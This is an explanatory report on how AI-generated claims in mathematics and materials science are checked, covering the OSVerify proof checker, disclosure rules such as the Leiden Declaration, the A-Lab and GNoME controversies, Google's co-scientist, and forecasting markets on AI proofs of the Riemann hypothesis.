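Paying experts to check papers can help, but only up to a point. In October, theHigherGeometer wrote that a big AI company was willing to pay $5 million for mathematicians to read AI-generated papers, or about $7,000 per paper. That implies roughly 700 papers, so the company was probably OpenAI, which had released 722 manuscripts that month. By theHigherGeometer's estimate, $7,000 would pay for about seven days of an expert's time. That is realistic for many papers, but paying reviewers doesn't increase the number of experts, and those who accept have less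 time for other papers.

arXiv has meanwhile decided to limit how many papers one person can submit, according to Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*. A limit of this kind stops individuals from flooding the server, but it probably won't do much about the overall growth. In the census, 95% of the authors of papers with substantive AI use appeared on no more than two of them, although one author appeared on 20. Most of the growth therefore came from many people who each wrote one or two papers.

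### How OSVerify checks a proof

If people can't read everything, AI systems could reject the worst papers first. OSVerify, the system that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, divides this work between two AI agents. It relies on the idea that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues describe the process:

1. The proposer reads the whole proof and looks for possible errors. It then splits the proof in half, and each half in half again, and searches every piece with the full text still available.
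2. The validator receives one suspected error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
3. The validator repeats each judgement 16 times. The share of "serious" verdicts becomes the score for that error.
4. OSVerify rejects the proof if its worst error scores above a chosen threshold.

A good checker must reject wrong proofs without rejecting many right ones. In a small test, the checking system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) rejected all ten wrong proofs, but also three of the eleven right ones. A checker that rejected real discoveries at the same rate would discard more than a quarter of them.

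Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of correct proofs that a checker may reject, for example to 5%, and then measure the share of incorrect proofs it rejects. They tested four methods on three sets of proofs already known to be correct or incorrect. Putnam100 uses problems from a competition for university students, Hard2Verify uses other difficult competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval uses research problems from First Proof.

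| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judgement | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The figures are the shares of wrong proofs that each method rejected. A zero means that the method rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, so it could stay within that limit only by accepting every proof.

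Suppose experts receive 1,000 research proofs, of which 100 are right. To find 95 of the right ones, they would have to read about 672 proofs with the 16-vote method, or about 434 with the trained version of OSVerify. Even with OSVerify, about 339 of the proofs they read would be wrong.

On research problems, the trained version of OSVerify passes about 95% of correct proofs and about 38% of wrong ones. These rates are s and f in the formula for the probability that an announced solution is correct. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 2.5, compared with 47.5 for the hypothetical developer's check. OSVerify is useful for deciding what to read first, but a pass is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

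These scores may be too low for current systems, because Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, in this case gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. In other ways the scores may be too high. FirstProof-Eval contains only 35 correct proofs, so a 5% limit allows a method to reject just one of them. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for scoring, and a threshold chosen in advance might do worse.

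### When the author and the checker are similar models

In October 2026, Chi, Liu and Nie published *On The Manin Constant*, an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in number theory. Yuri Manin conjectured in 1971 that a number attached to certain elliptic curves, which are curves defined by cubic equations, is always 1 or −1. Agents running GPT-6 Astra wrote the draft on which the paper is based. Chi then ran twelve separate checks on it with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none reported a mistake.

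The draft claimed that a certain power series always has rational coefficients, which is false for some of the curves it covered. This mistake did not invalidate the theorem. OSVerify found it using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than either of the other two, and suggested how to fix the three affected passages.

Even if each of twelve independent checks had an 80% chance of missing the error, all twelve would miss it only about 7% of the time. Either the error was extremely hard for these models to notice, or the checks were not independent. Shurui Liu, one of the paper's three authors, also helped to develop OSVerify, and the paper doesn't report a run of GPT-5.6 Sol without OSVerify. The case suggests, but doesn't prove, that the method of checking can matter more than the strength of the model.

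A model that makes a mistake while writing a proof is likely to miss it when reviewing the proof. Jin and colleagues found that OpenAI systems were used in 60% of the papers that disclosed any use of AI. If a journal checks those papers with another OpenAI model, that model may miss the mistakes the first one made.

When authors check a paper with a model before submission, a later check by the same model is even less informative. Suppose 100 papers each contain one serious error, and the authors use a model that finds 80 of the errors, which they fix before submitting. A referee who runs the same model on the other 20 papers will probably find nothing, although all 20 are wrong. The referee's check therefore adds almost no evidence, even though the authors' check improved the literature.

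The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a possible example in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' group blog Proofs and Prompts. He and his colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers. It flagged major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. The later figure is only two papers, but if the rate had stayed at 6%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer such papers only about 1% of the time.

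Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that authors had already checked their drafts with AI and corrected the errors it found, but he adds that models may find it harder to spot errors in arguments that AI wrote. The first explanation would mean that the papers are more reliable, and the second only that the checker misses more errors. Experts could test which is right by reading a random sample of the papers in which GPT-6.1 Sol found no error.

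Authors may also hesitate to share an unpublished proof with an AI company. In a comment on Gehrunger's post, an anonymous reader warned, "You can get buckmastered", referring to Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes.

The best second check is one that fails in different ways from the first, such as a Lean proof, a direct calculation or an expert reader. AI checks can still work well alongside these. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify inside an automated solver that proved three open conjectures related to the Langlands programme, and human experts then confirmed the proofs.

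### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have proposed several rules to make claims easier to check. The most prominent are in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

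The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools and computing resources they used, to search actively for earlier work that deserves credit, and to provide formal proofs where feasible. It says human authors remain responsible for any errors. It asks mathematical organisations to insist on publication in peer-reviewed venues, since press releases and blog posts "cannot replace peer-review or community scrutiny". Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", it advises governments to consult experts instead of relying on announcements.

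Its proposed standards also apply to companies that work with mathematicians, but it can't force companies to meet them. The standards don't cover reporting failed attempts, so a company could follow every disclosure rule and still announce only its successes.

### Disclosing attempts, prompts and human help

First Proof's organisers went further in addressing human help by asking for complete transcripts and later running the systems themselves. Johnson describes the project as an attempt to regain control of a story that technology companies had been telling.

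Jiang and colleagues propose a checklist for reports of AI results. It covers the exact statement, the extent of the checking, the workflow and its cost, the available files, the human contribution, and the evidence of originality and importance. They want this information for each version of a project, because a final proof doesn't show how many times people changed the prompt, the model or the target. They also treat rebuilding a formal proof from its files, running the AI system again and working through the argument independently as separate tasks.

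The Manin constant paper shows how much such disclosure can reveal. An appendix by Chi and colleagues quotes many of the prompts and describes how the work developed:

- The agents first claimed to have proved the conjecture, but the authors found that they had proved only a weaker statement.
- The turning point came when Chi suggested looking at global properties of the curves, such as their rational points, rather than only local ones.
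- Ping Nie, another of the authors, then started a new session and told the model only that a 22-page proof with a new idea existed. It found a cleaner argument.
- Later, an automated system received nothing but the statement of the conjecture and found essentially the same proof.

A reader would think the AI needed no help after seeing only the last run, but might think it needed an expert after seeing only Chi's prompts. The appendix also names an earlier paper by Hongbo Yin that used a similar method. Search logs show that the agents had not opened it before they found the solution, but the authors can't rule out that the models had learned it in training. A model that had first been asked about Yin's paper needed only one more prompt to reproduce much of the proof.

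*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure. The equivalent for a company would be a list of every problem it attempted, the number and cost of its runs, and any human suggestions. Outsiders would still have to trust the list unless someone else ran the test, as in First Proof.

### Objections to the rules

The demand for peer-reviewed publication is the easiest to criticise. In *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, Goldman (2026) argues that mathematicians no longer need them and notes that complaints about the journal system long predate AI. Craven observes that researchers need journal publications for their careers, but OpenAI doesn't and gains more from a press release. He asks why the output of language models should go to journals when human authors need the space.

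Tao also doubts that journals suit AI-generated proofs, which often lack the usual account of how the author arrived at the argument. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he likens adapting AI for journals to refitting cars for streets built for people. He suggests separate libraries of rough proofs that people can later improve. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes an open website where mathematicians would discuss, correct, attribute and eventually validate AI-generated results. The site would make the checking visible but would rely on the same limited group of experts.

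A more serious objection is that waiting withholds useful results, because other mathematicians can't build on a proof they haven't seen. Within days of the unit-distance disproof, people were working on better versions. The declaration accepts some delay, saying that its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". But a rule against announcing results before a journal accepts them would have kept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis secret long after the Lean community had certified it.

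This objection applies much less to disclosure and automatic checking. Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours per paper, so a company with enough computing power could have run it on all 722 of OpenAI's October manuscripts in an afternoon, although people would have needed longer to confirm the errors it reported. A company could also publish a proof immediately, label it as unchecked and say how many problems it had attempted. Readers would get the result just as early and could better judge how far to trust it.

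Disclosure has a different weakness, since honest authors may suffer for it. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) reports that the mathematician M. Weinreich wants departments to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions. The post notes that it is unclear whether such papers could cite results that used AI. Weinreich's policy would give authors who used AI a strong reason to hide it. Fewer would then disclose it, and a census like that of Jin and colleagues would miss more AI use.

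## Claims in the laboratory sciences

A chemist who claims to have made a new compound has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. The claim depends on a sample, a measurement of the sample and an interpretation of the measurement, and a mistake in any of them can make the claim false. A language model is a poor substitute for such a checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

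### The A-Lab's new compounds

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. On 29 November 2023 *Nature* published the team's paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

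The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals, many of which exist only as calculations. For each one, the A-Lab followed the same steps:

1. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make the compound.
2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product.
3. An instrument recorded how the product scattered X-rays, and two more models worked out from the pattern which compounds it contained.
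4. If the target made up no more than half of the product, an algorithm proposed another recipe.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon posted objections on X. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton then suggested that they analyse the paper together. The resulting analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 7 March 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

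Most of the argument is about how to read an X-ray pattern. A crystal scatters X-rays into a series of peaks, whose positions and heights depend on where its atoms are. In Rietveld refinement, chemists calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would give, then adjust the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit does not prove that the structure is right, because a mixture of known compounds may fit just as well.

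Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classified as full successes.

| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted too poorly to identify the compound | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
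| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns disordered crystals, in which two elements share a set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a crystal of mixed salts. The Materials Project contains only ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions, because the usual calculations cannot place three quarters of one atom and a quarter of another at the same position.

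One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how this can make an old material look like a discovery. If magnesium and nickel had separate positions, as the database predicted, the diffraction pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacks it. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the width of the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab team's structure file gives 4.203, about a quarter of the way, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

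X-rays cannot always distinguish ordered and disordered versions of a compound. They scatter off electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51, so the two versions of a compound containing both elements give almost identical patterns. Five of the A-Lab's products were compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal, and known disordered versions explained all five.

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

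In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had checked this work. They stood by 36 of 40 reported successes, called the other four inconclusive, and dropped one further compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, has "inorganic" in its title where the original had "novel". It gives a success rate of 36 out of 57, although a one-line summary published with it still mentions 41 "novel compounds".

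In their correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty but not the one about synthesis. They count a target as made if a partly disordered version of it forms, while their critics regard that version as a different material, usually one already known. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes with little human help, so it is still good evidence that robots can plan and carry out syntheses, but it is no longer evidence that they discovered dozens of materials.

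### GNoME's predicted crystals

On the day the A-Lab paper appeared, *Nature* also published *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). It describes GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that predict the energy of a crystal. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known or predicted compounds, with the same elements in the same proportions, has a lower total energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with earlier databases, and 381,000 of them remained stable when also compared with one another. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

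Other researchers had made 736 of the 381,000 crystals GNoME predicted, which shows that its predictions can be right. But these were only about 0.2% of the total, and the researchers had found them without GNoME.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten of the predicted crystals at random and, for each one, found a known crystal with essentially the same structure. If a quarter of the predictions had no such match, all ten crystals in a random sample would have one only about 6% of the time.

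The explanation is again disorder. GNoME's energy calculations treat a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, where heat cannot mix up its atoms. One of the ten predictions puts zirconium and hafnium in separate positions, but the two elements are so similar that they would almost certainly share positions in a real crystal. About 11% of the database also consists of compounds of highly radioactive elements, including actinium, of which a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

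Cheetham and Seshadri's comparison has a limit, because a known structure with different elements can still be a new compound. Their own definition of novelty allows for this, and they were impressed that GNoME could find such compositions. Their criticism is strongest for crystals that would be new only if nearly identical elements did not mix. Google DeepMind did not retract anything, and Silicon Republic quotes a spokesperson as saying the company stood by "all claims" in the paper.

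### A test of 34 predictions in 2026

A more direct way to judge such databases is to try to make some of the compounds they predict. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, did this with 34 three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, then held some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week to let the atoms settle.

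| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database predicted | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another crystal with elements mixed at random | 1 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something other than the prediction, not fully identified | 4 |

Of the six compounds that formed as predicted, only three were clearly new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The team found two others in old papers, but only after a later, more thorough search. The databases had not marked these two as known, much as Bloom's list of Erdős problems had not marked some problems as solved. The sixth had a structure type that chemists already knew from the same three elements in different proportions.

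A separate model that estimates how likely a compound is to be disordered from its formula alone would have helped. It assigned a probability of more than 50% to nine of the ten disordered compounds and 20% or less to all three new ones. It would not have prevented every failure, because most of the compounds that broke up into other substances also scored 20% or less.

Three out of 34 is about 9%, but the rate depends heavily on the choice of targets, as it does with mathematical benchmarks. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that succeeded with 15 of 16 predictions from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides.

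Compounds proposed by generative models can also turn out to be already known. Microsoft demonstrated its crystal-design model MatterGen by presenting TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, as new. Juelsholt (2026) reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was in MatterGen's training data. Chemists had made a disordered form of it in 1971.

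### Google's AI co-scientist and the stolen tails

In February 2025 Google announced a system called AI co-scientist, in which several copies of its Gemini model propose and criticise hypotheses, then rank them in a tournament. Its best-known success concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a particular kind of bacterium. Some pieces of DNA in bacteria, called cf-PICIs, can build their own heads but not tails. Biologists wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had nevertheless spread to many bacterial species, sometimes taking genes for antibiotic resistance with them.

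A group at Imperial College London had already found how cf-PICIs get into new bacterial species but had not yet published the finding. Imperial's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a borrowed tail can carry a cf-PICI into a new species. The biologists put the question to Google's system, and after two days its top-ranked hypothesis was the same as theirs.

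The Live Science headline *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* implicitly equates the system's two days with the biologists' ten years, much of which they spent on experiments. The system ran no experiments, and the biologists told Live Science that they would still have needed to do theirs if they had used it from the start.

According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received the research question, the introduction to the biologists' paper and the list of references. It had access to the group's 2023 paper on how cf-PICIs take tails from phages. At that time the biologists thought cf-PICIs could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up loose tails outside it. The system extended a known mechanism to a wider range of phages, possibly because it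 did not start from the assumption that had held the biologists back.

José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, was impressed that the system reached the hypothesis his team had arrived at "through years of painstaking scientific research". In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the biologists assessed the five highest-ranked hypotheses and reported that some had opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

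The case is good evidence that the system could propose a correct and useful hypothesis from published clues, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because the biologists asked one question and already knew the answer. If they hadn't known it, they would have had to do the experiments to tell which hypothesis on the system's ranked list was right.

### Drug candidates that work in a dish

The same system also made predictions whose outcome nobody knew. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five from its top 30 suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers also asked for drugs that no preclinical study had linked to the disease. Specialists tested three of these, and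 only KIRA6 had a strong effect.

They measured the amount of KIRA6 needed to produce half its maximum effect on each kind of cell. A smaller amount means a more potent drug.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in KIRA6's potency between the KG-1a and TK6 cells, which suggests that a dose might kill one kind and spare the other. Against two of the four leukaemia lines, however, the drug was five to ten times less potent than against the TK6 cells. The experiment confirms that KIRA6 acts strongly on one type of leukaemia cell, but does not show that it would help patients. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cannot replace animal studies and clinical trials. Another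 of the system's suggestions, binimetinib, was potent against three of the four leukaemia lines but had shown little benefit for heavily treated patients in an earlier trial.

### Candidates, samples and discoveries

Headline writers have used "discovered" for three different achievements. A predicted candidate is a calculation or hypothesis. A synthesised sample is a real substance, but its maker may have misidentified it. A confirmed discovery requires evidence that the substance is what its maker says it is, that no known material explains the measurements equally well, and that nobody had reported it before. Ideally, another laboratory has also made it.

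Most of GNoME's crystals are candidates and the A-Lab produced samples, but there is stronger evidence that ZrPt₅Si is a new compound. It began as a database entry, and after a week in the furnace 97% of the sample had the predicted structure. Di Gianluca and colleagues then searched the literature and found no earlier report of it. In their test, all 34 candidates yielded samples but only three new compounds resulted, so counting every candidate or sample as a discovery would have exaggerated the result elevenfold.

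A failed synthesis doesn't prove that a candidate material can't be made. The A-Lab failed to make Mg₃NiO₄ in its 17 days of autonomous work, and the team reported success only after regrinding the product by hand and heating it to a higher temperature. Leeman and colleagues concluded that this sample was disordered, but added that another method might still produce the ordered crystal.

In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) want laboratories to count attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. They give the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, which drove about 90% of a 32-kilometre distance using autonomous navigation. This figure is evidence about the rover's driving but not about the rocks it studied.

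### How the lags compare with mathematics

| Claim | Announced | First outside verdict | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab's new compounds | 29 November 2023 | Objections by December 2023, full reanalysis in March 2024 | Correction in 2026 |
| GNoME's stable crystals | 29 November 2023 | Critique in April 2024 | Google DeepMind stands by its claims |
| Co-scientist's phage hypothesis | February 2025 | Already confirmed by unpublished experiments | Google's paper in *Nature*, 19 May 2026 |
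| Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | None before OpenAI withdrew them | Withdrawn on 7 October 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | Lean community certified it on 21 November | Shorter proof on 25 November |

The A-Lab took 17 days to make its samples, its critics took just over three months to publish a reanalysis, and the correction took more than two years. Most of the delay came from disagreement about what the diffraction patterns showed and what "new" meant, and from the time it took to publish a correction. Slow experiments were not the cause, because neither side had to repeat the syntheses. Leeman and colleagues converted the published graphs back into numbers, and the A-Lab team reanalysed the patterns it already had.

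Mathematics has the same kind of delay when a result depends on expert judgement, as Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture did. The Riemann proof avoided it because anyone could run the same checks on the same files.

Materials science could adopt part of this arrangement. Laboratories can publish raw diffraction data with their claims, and Leeman and colleagues call for a reliable AI tool for Rietveld refinement. A program that first checked each pattern against known compounds and disordered mixtures could probably have flagged many of the A-Lab's errors within a day. Claims that need new samples would still take longer to check, since even the relatively fast method used by Di Gianluca and colleagues included a week in the furnace. Confirming a claim about a drug such as KIRA6 would require clinical trials, which usually take years.

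## What forecasters and the public concluded

Some people who could not check a proof themselves recorded their beliefs about it as numbers on forecasting websites, so their expectations can be compared with what happened. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities or dates, and the site combines them into a community forecast. Users bet play money on Manifold and real money on Kalshi. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 29 cents, people usually take the price to mean that the event has a 29% chance of happening.

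### Dated forecasts

Sceptical forecasters were right at first. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by the users clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025. In November 2024, 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1%, and no AI system met the deadline.

Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. By November 2025, the 230 forecasters who answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance. At that time, the 21 people who answered a related question gave a median date of December 2059 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a Metaculus forecast for the hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to about 2035 just before the proof appeared.

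Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covers a list of conjectures copied from Wikipedia, including the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Another Manifold market, listed by Coinrithm, gave AI a 42% chance of resolving the Riemann hypothesis before 2035. A third, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, stood at 3%.

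| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | It didn't |
| October 2025 | AI solves one of the 129 conjectures before 2027 | 18% | Jacobian counterexample in July 2026, Riemann proof in November |
| November 2025 | Someone solves the Riemann hypothesis | Median of December 2059 | Proved in November 2026 |
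| April 2026 | AI solves one of the 129 conjectures before 2027 | 29% | As above |
| April 2026 | OpenAI finds the first Riemann proof before 2027 | 3% | Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude found it |
| June 2026 | AI resolves the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 | 42% | Proved in November 2026, with human guidance |
| Mid-November 2026 | Someone solves the Riemann hypothesis | Median of about 2035 | Proved within days |

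A forecast's median date leaves a 50% chance that the proof comes earlier, so an early proof doesn't contradict the forecast. If the chance of a proof is the same every year, a median 34 years away implies a 2% chance in the first year, and a median nine years away implies about 7%. The forecasters of November 2025 were therefore surprised by an event they had considered unlikely but possible. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus users seldom update their numbers, so their real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

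They also had little warning. The timeline in Alpöge's letter about the proof runs from an OpenAI result announced on 6 October to 16 November, so most of the progress he lists took place in six weeks. In August, Anthropic had played down its partial result on the zeros of the zeta function. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as not expecting those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. That statement was only about those techniques and may have been right, since the November proof seems to have grown out of other ideas. But a reader who took it as an estimate of how far away a proof was would have been badly misled.

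Claude made a worse forecast than any of these. According to Mowshowitz, it gave a 0.05% chance that an effort of this kind would prove the hypothesis within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the chance per year is constant, even the Metaculus median of 2035 implies almost 1% for 40 days. When Claude reviewed its mistakes, it decided that the biggest was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask whether something will happen in the next 40 days if it may have happened already.

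### Thin markets

Few people traded on most of these questions, so the prices are rough estimates. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put the chance of a solution in 2025–2029 at 55%. On a second Manifold question with the same wording, the chance was 31%.

Some forecasts are inconsistent even within one market. In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave AI a 68% chance of solving one of the 129 conjectures before 2032 but only 66% before 2033, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. In October 2025, they gave 17% to the last months of that year, and only one more percentage point to the whole of 2026.

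Manifold's market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* was even smaller. In a copy saved in February 2026, "No proof" stood at 75%, after 16 traders had exchanged 282 units of play money. In another copy, with 20 traders and 363 units, it stood at 86%. The rules also distorted this price. If no proof appeared in time, the market would resolve as "N/A", which on Manifold cancels the bets and returns the stakes. A trader who bought "No proof" and held it until the market resolved would therefore lose the stake if a proof appeared and only get it back if none did.

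On Kalshi, people could bet on whether AI would solve another problem from Epoch AI's FrontierMath Open Problems. ClearMarket's *Will AI solve another Frontier Math Problem by December 31, 2025?* (2026) lists the prices on 3 June 2026 as 35%, 72% and 77%, apparently for deadlines at the start of July, October and January. Because the contract pays if AI solves any one problem, even the 77% price is consistent with a low chance for each problem. If the set has 50 problems and each independently has a 3% chance of being solved, the chance that at least one is solved is 78%.

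### Resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is the written rule that decides how a forecasting question is settled. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calls such rules the small print and cites a question on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "out of power". The rule counted him as out if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, so missing a meeting because he was stuck in a lift could arguably have counted.

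For mathematical claims, the resolution rule determines how much of the verification lag a forecast includes. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median was December 2033 when 14 people had answered, December 2035 with 17 and June 2035 with 20. These dates include the years a journal may need, though readers could easily take them as estimates of when AI would be able to solve a Millennium problem. The independence requirement probably excludes the Riemann proof, which Alpöge guided. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fits that requirement better but would still have to appear in a journal.

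Forecasting questions take longest to resolve when they depend on a prize. Kalshi's rules, as copied in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, require an official award by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so an award before 2028 was possible only if a journal had published a solution by the end of 2025, and none had. Yet in June 2026 the contract for an award before 2028 still traded at 13%. That summer, forecasters predicted too late a date for AI to solve a Millennium problem and too early a date for anyone to receive a prize for one.

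These contracts will probably stay open for a long time. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* notes that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that a decision on the Riemann proof was pending. On 6 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported that formal verification alone does not meet the rules. Kalshi's wording could cause another dispute because it excludes disproofs unless a market specifically includes them. If the institute awarded a prize for the discovery that a fluid can blow up, traders could argue about whether that is the "positive proof" the rule requires.

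The opposite mistake is to pay out on the first claim. A market that relied on statements by company executives would have paid out in October 2025 for ten Erdős problems whose solutions were already in the literature. A vague rule can have a similar effect. According to ClearMarket, Kalshi had not committed to a source for the FrontierMath contracts, so its staff might have to decide whether a headline was enough. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* explicitly does not require recognition from the institute that awards the prize.

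Two of the Manifold markets handle the lag well, because under their rules a slow review can't make a correct forecast count as wrong. The one about OpenAI and the Riemann hypothesis uses the date of public release to decide who was first, and its deadline can be extended while experts are unsure about a proof. The market on 129 conjectures also dates a solution by its posting, but counts it only once most mathematicians accept it.

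Even so, it isn't clear how the market on 129 conjectures should settle. The AI must have done more than 90% of the work, so the months of human guidance may disqualify the Riemann proof. In March 2026 the market's creator added that if a problem has several versions, the AI must settle the strongest one or all of them. That may disqualify the Jacobian counterexample, which refutes the general conjecture but leaves the two-dimensional case open.

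A better question would treat the stages separately. The market on the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 combines a proof, its acceptance and its publication in one condition. In February 2026, its creator could have written three questions instead:

| Stage | Question | Answer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Will an AI developer, or a mathematician it employs, publicly release a complete proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2028? | Yes, on 20 November |
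| Certification | Will the Lean and Mathlib communities, or three specialists with no ties to the developer, confirm before 2029 that a proof or disproof released in that way is correct? | Yes, on 21 November |
| Publication | Will a refereed mathematics journal publish it before 2030? | Open |

The first question covers only AI developers because amateurs release claimed proofs every year. A fourth question could cover autonomy, with a named panel reading the prompts to decide whether a person supplied the main ideas.

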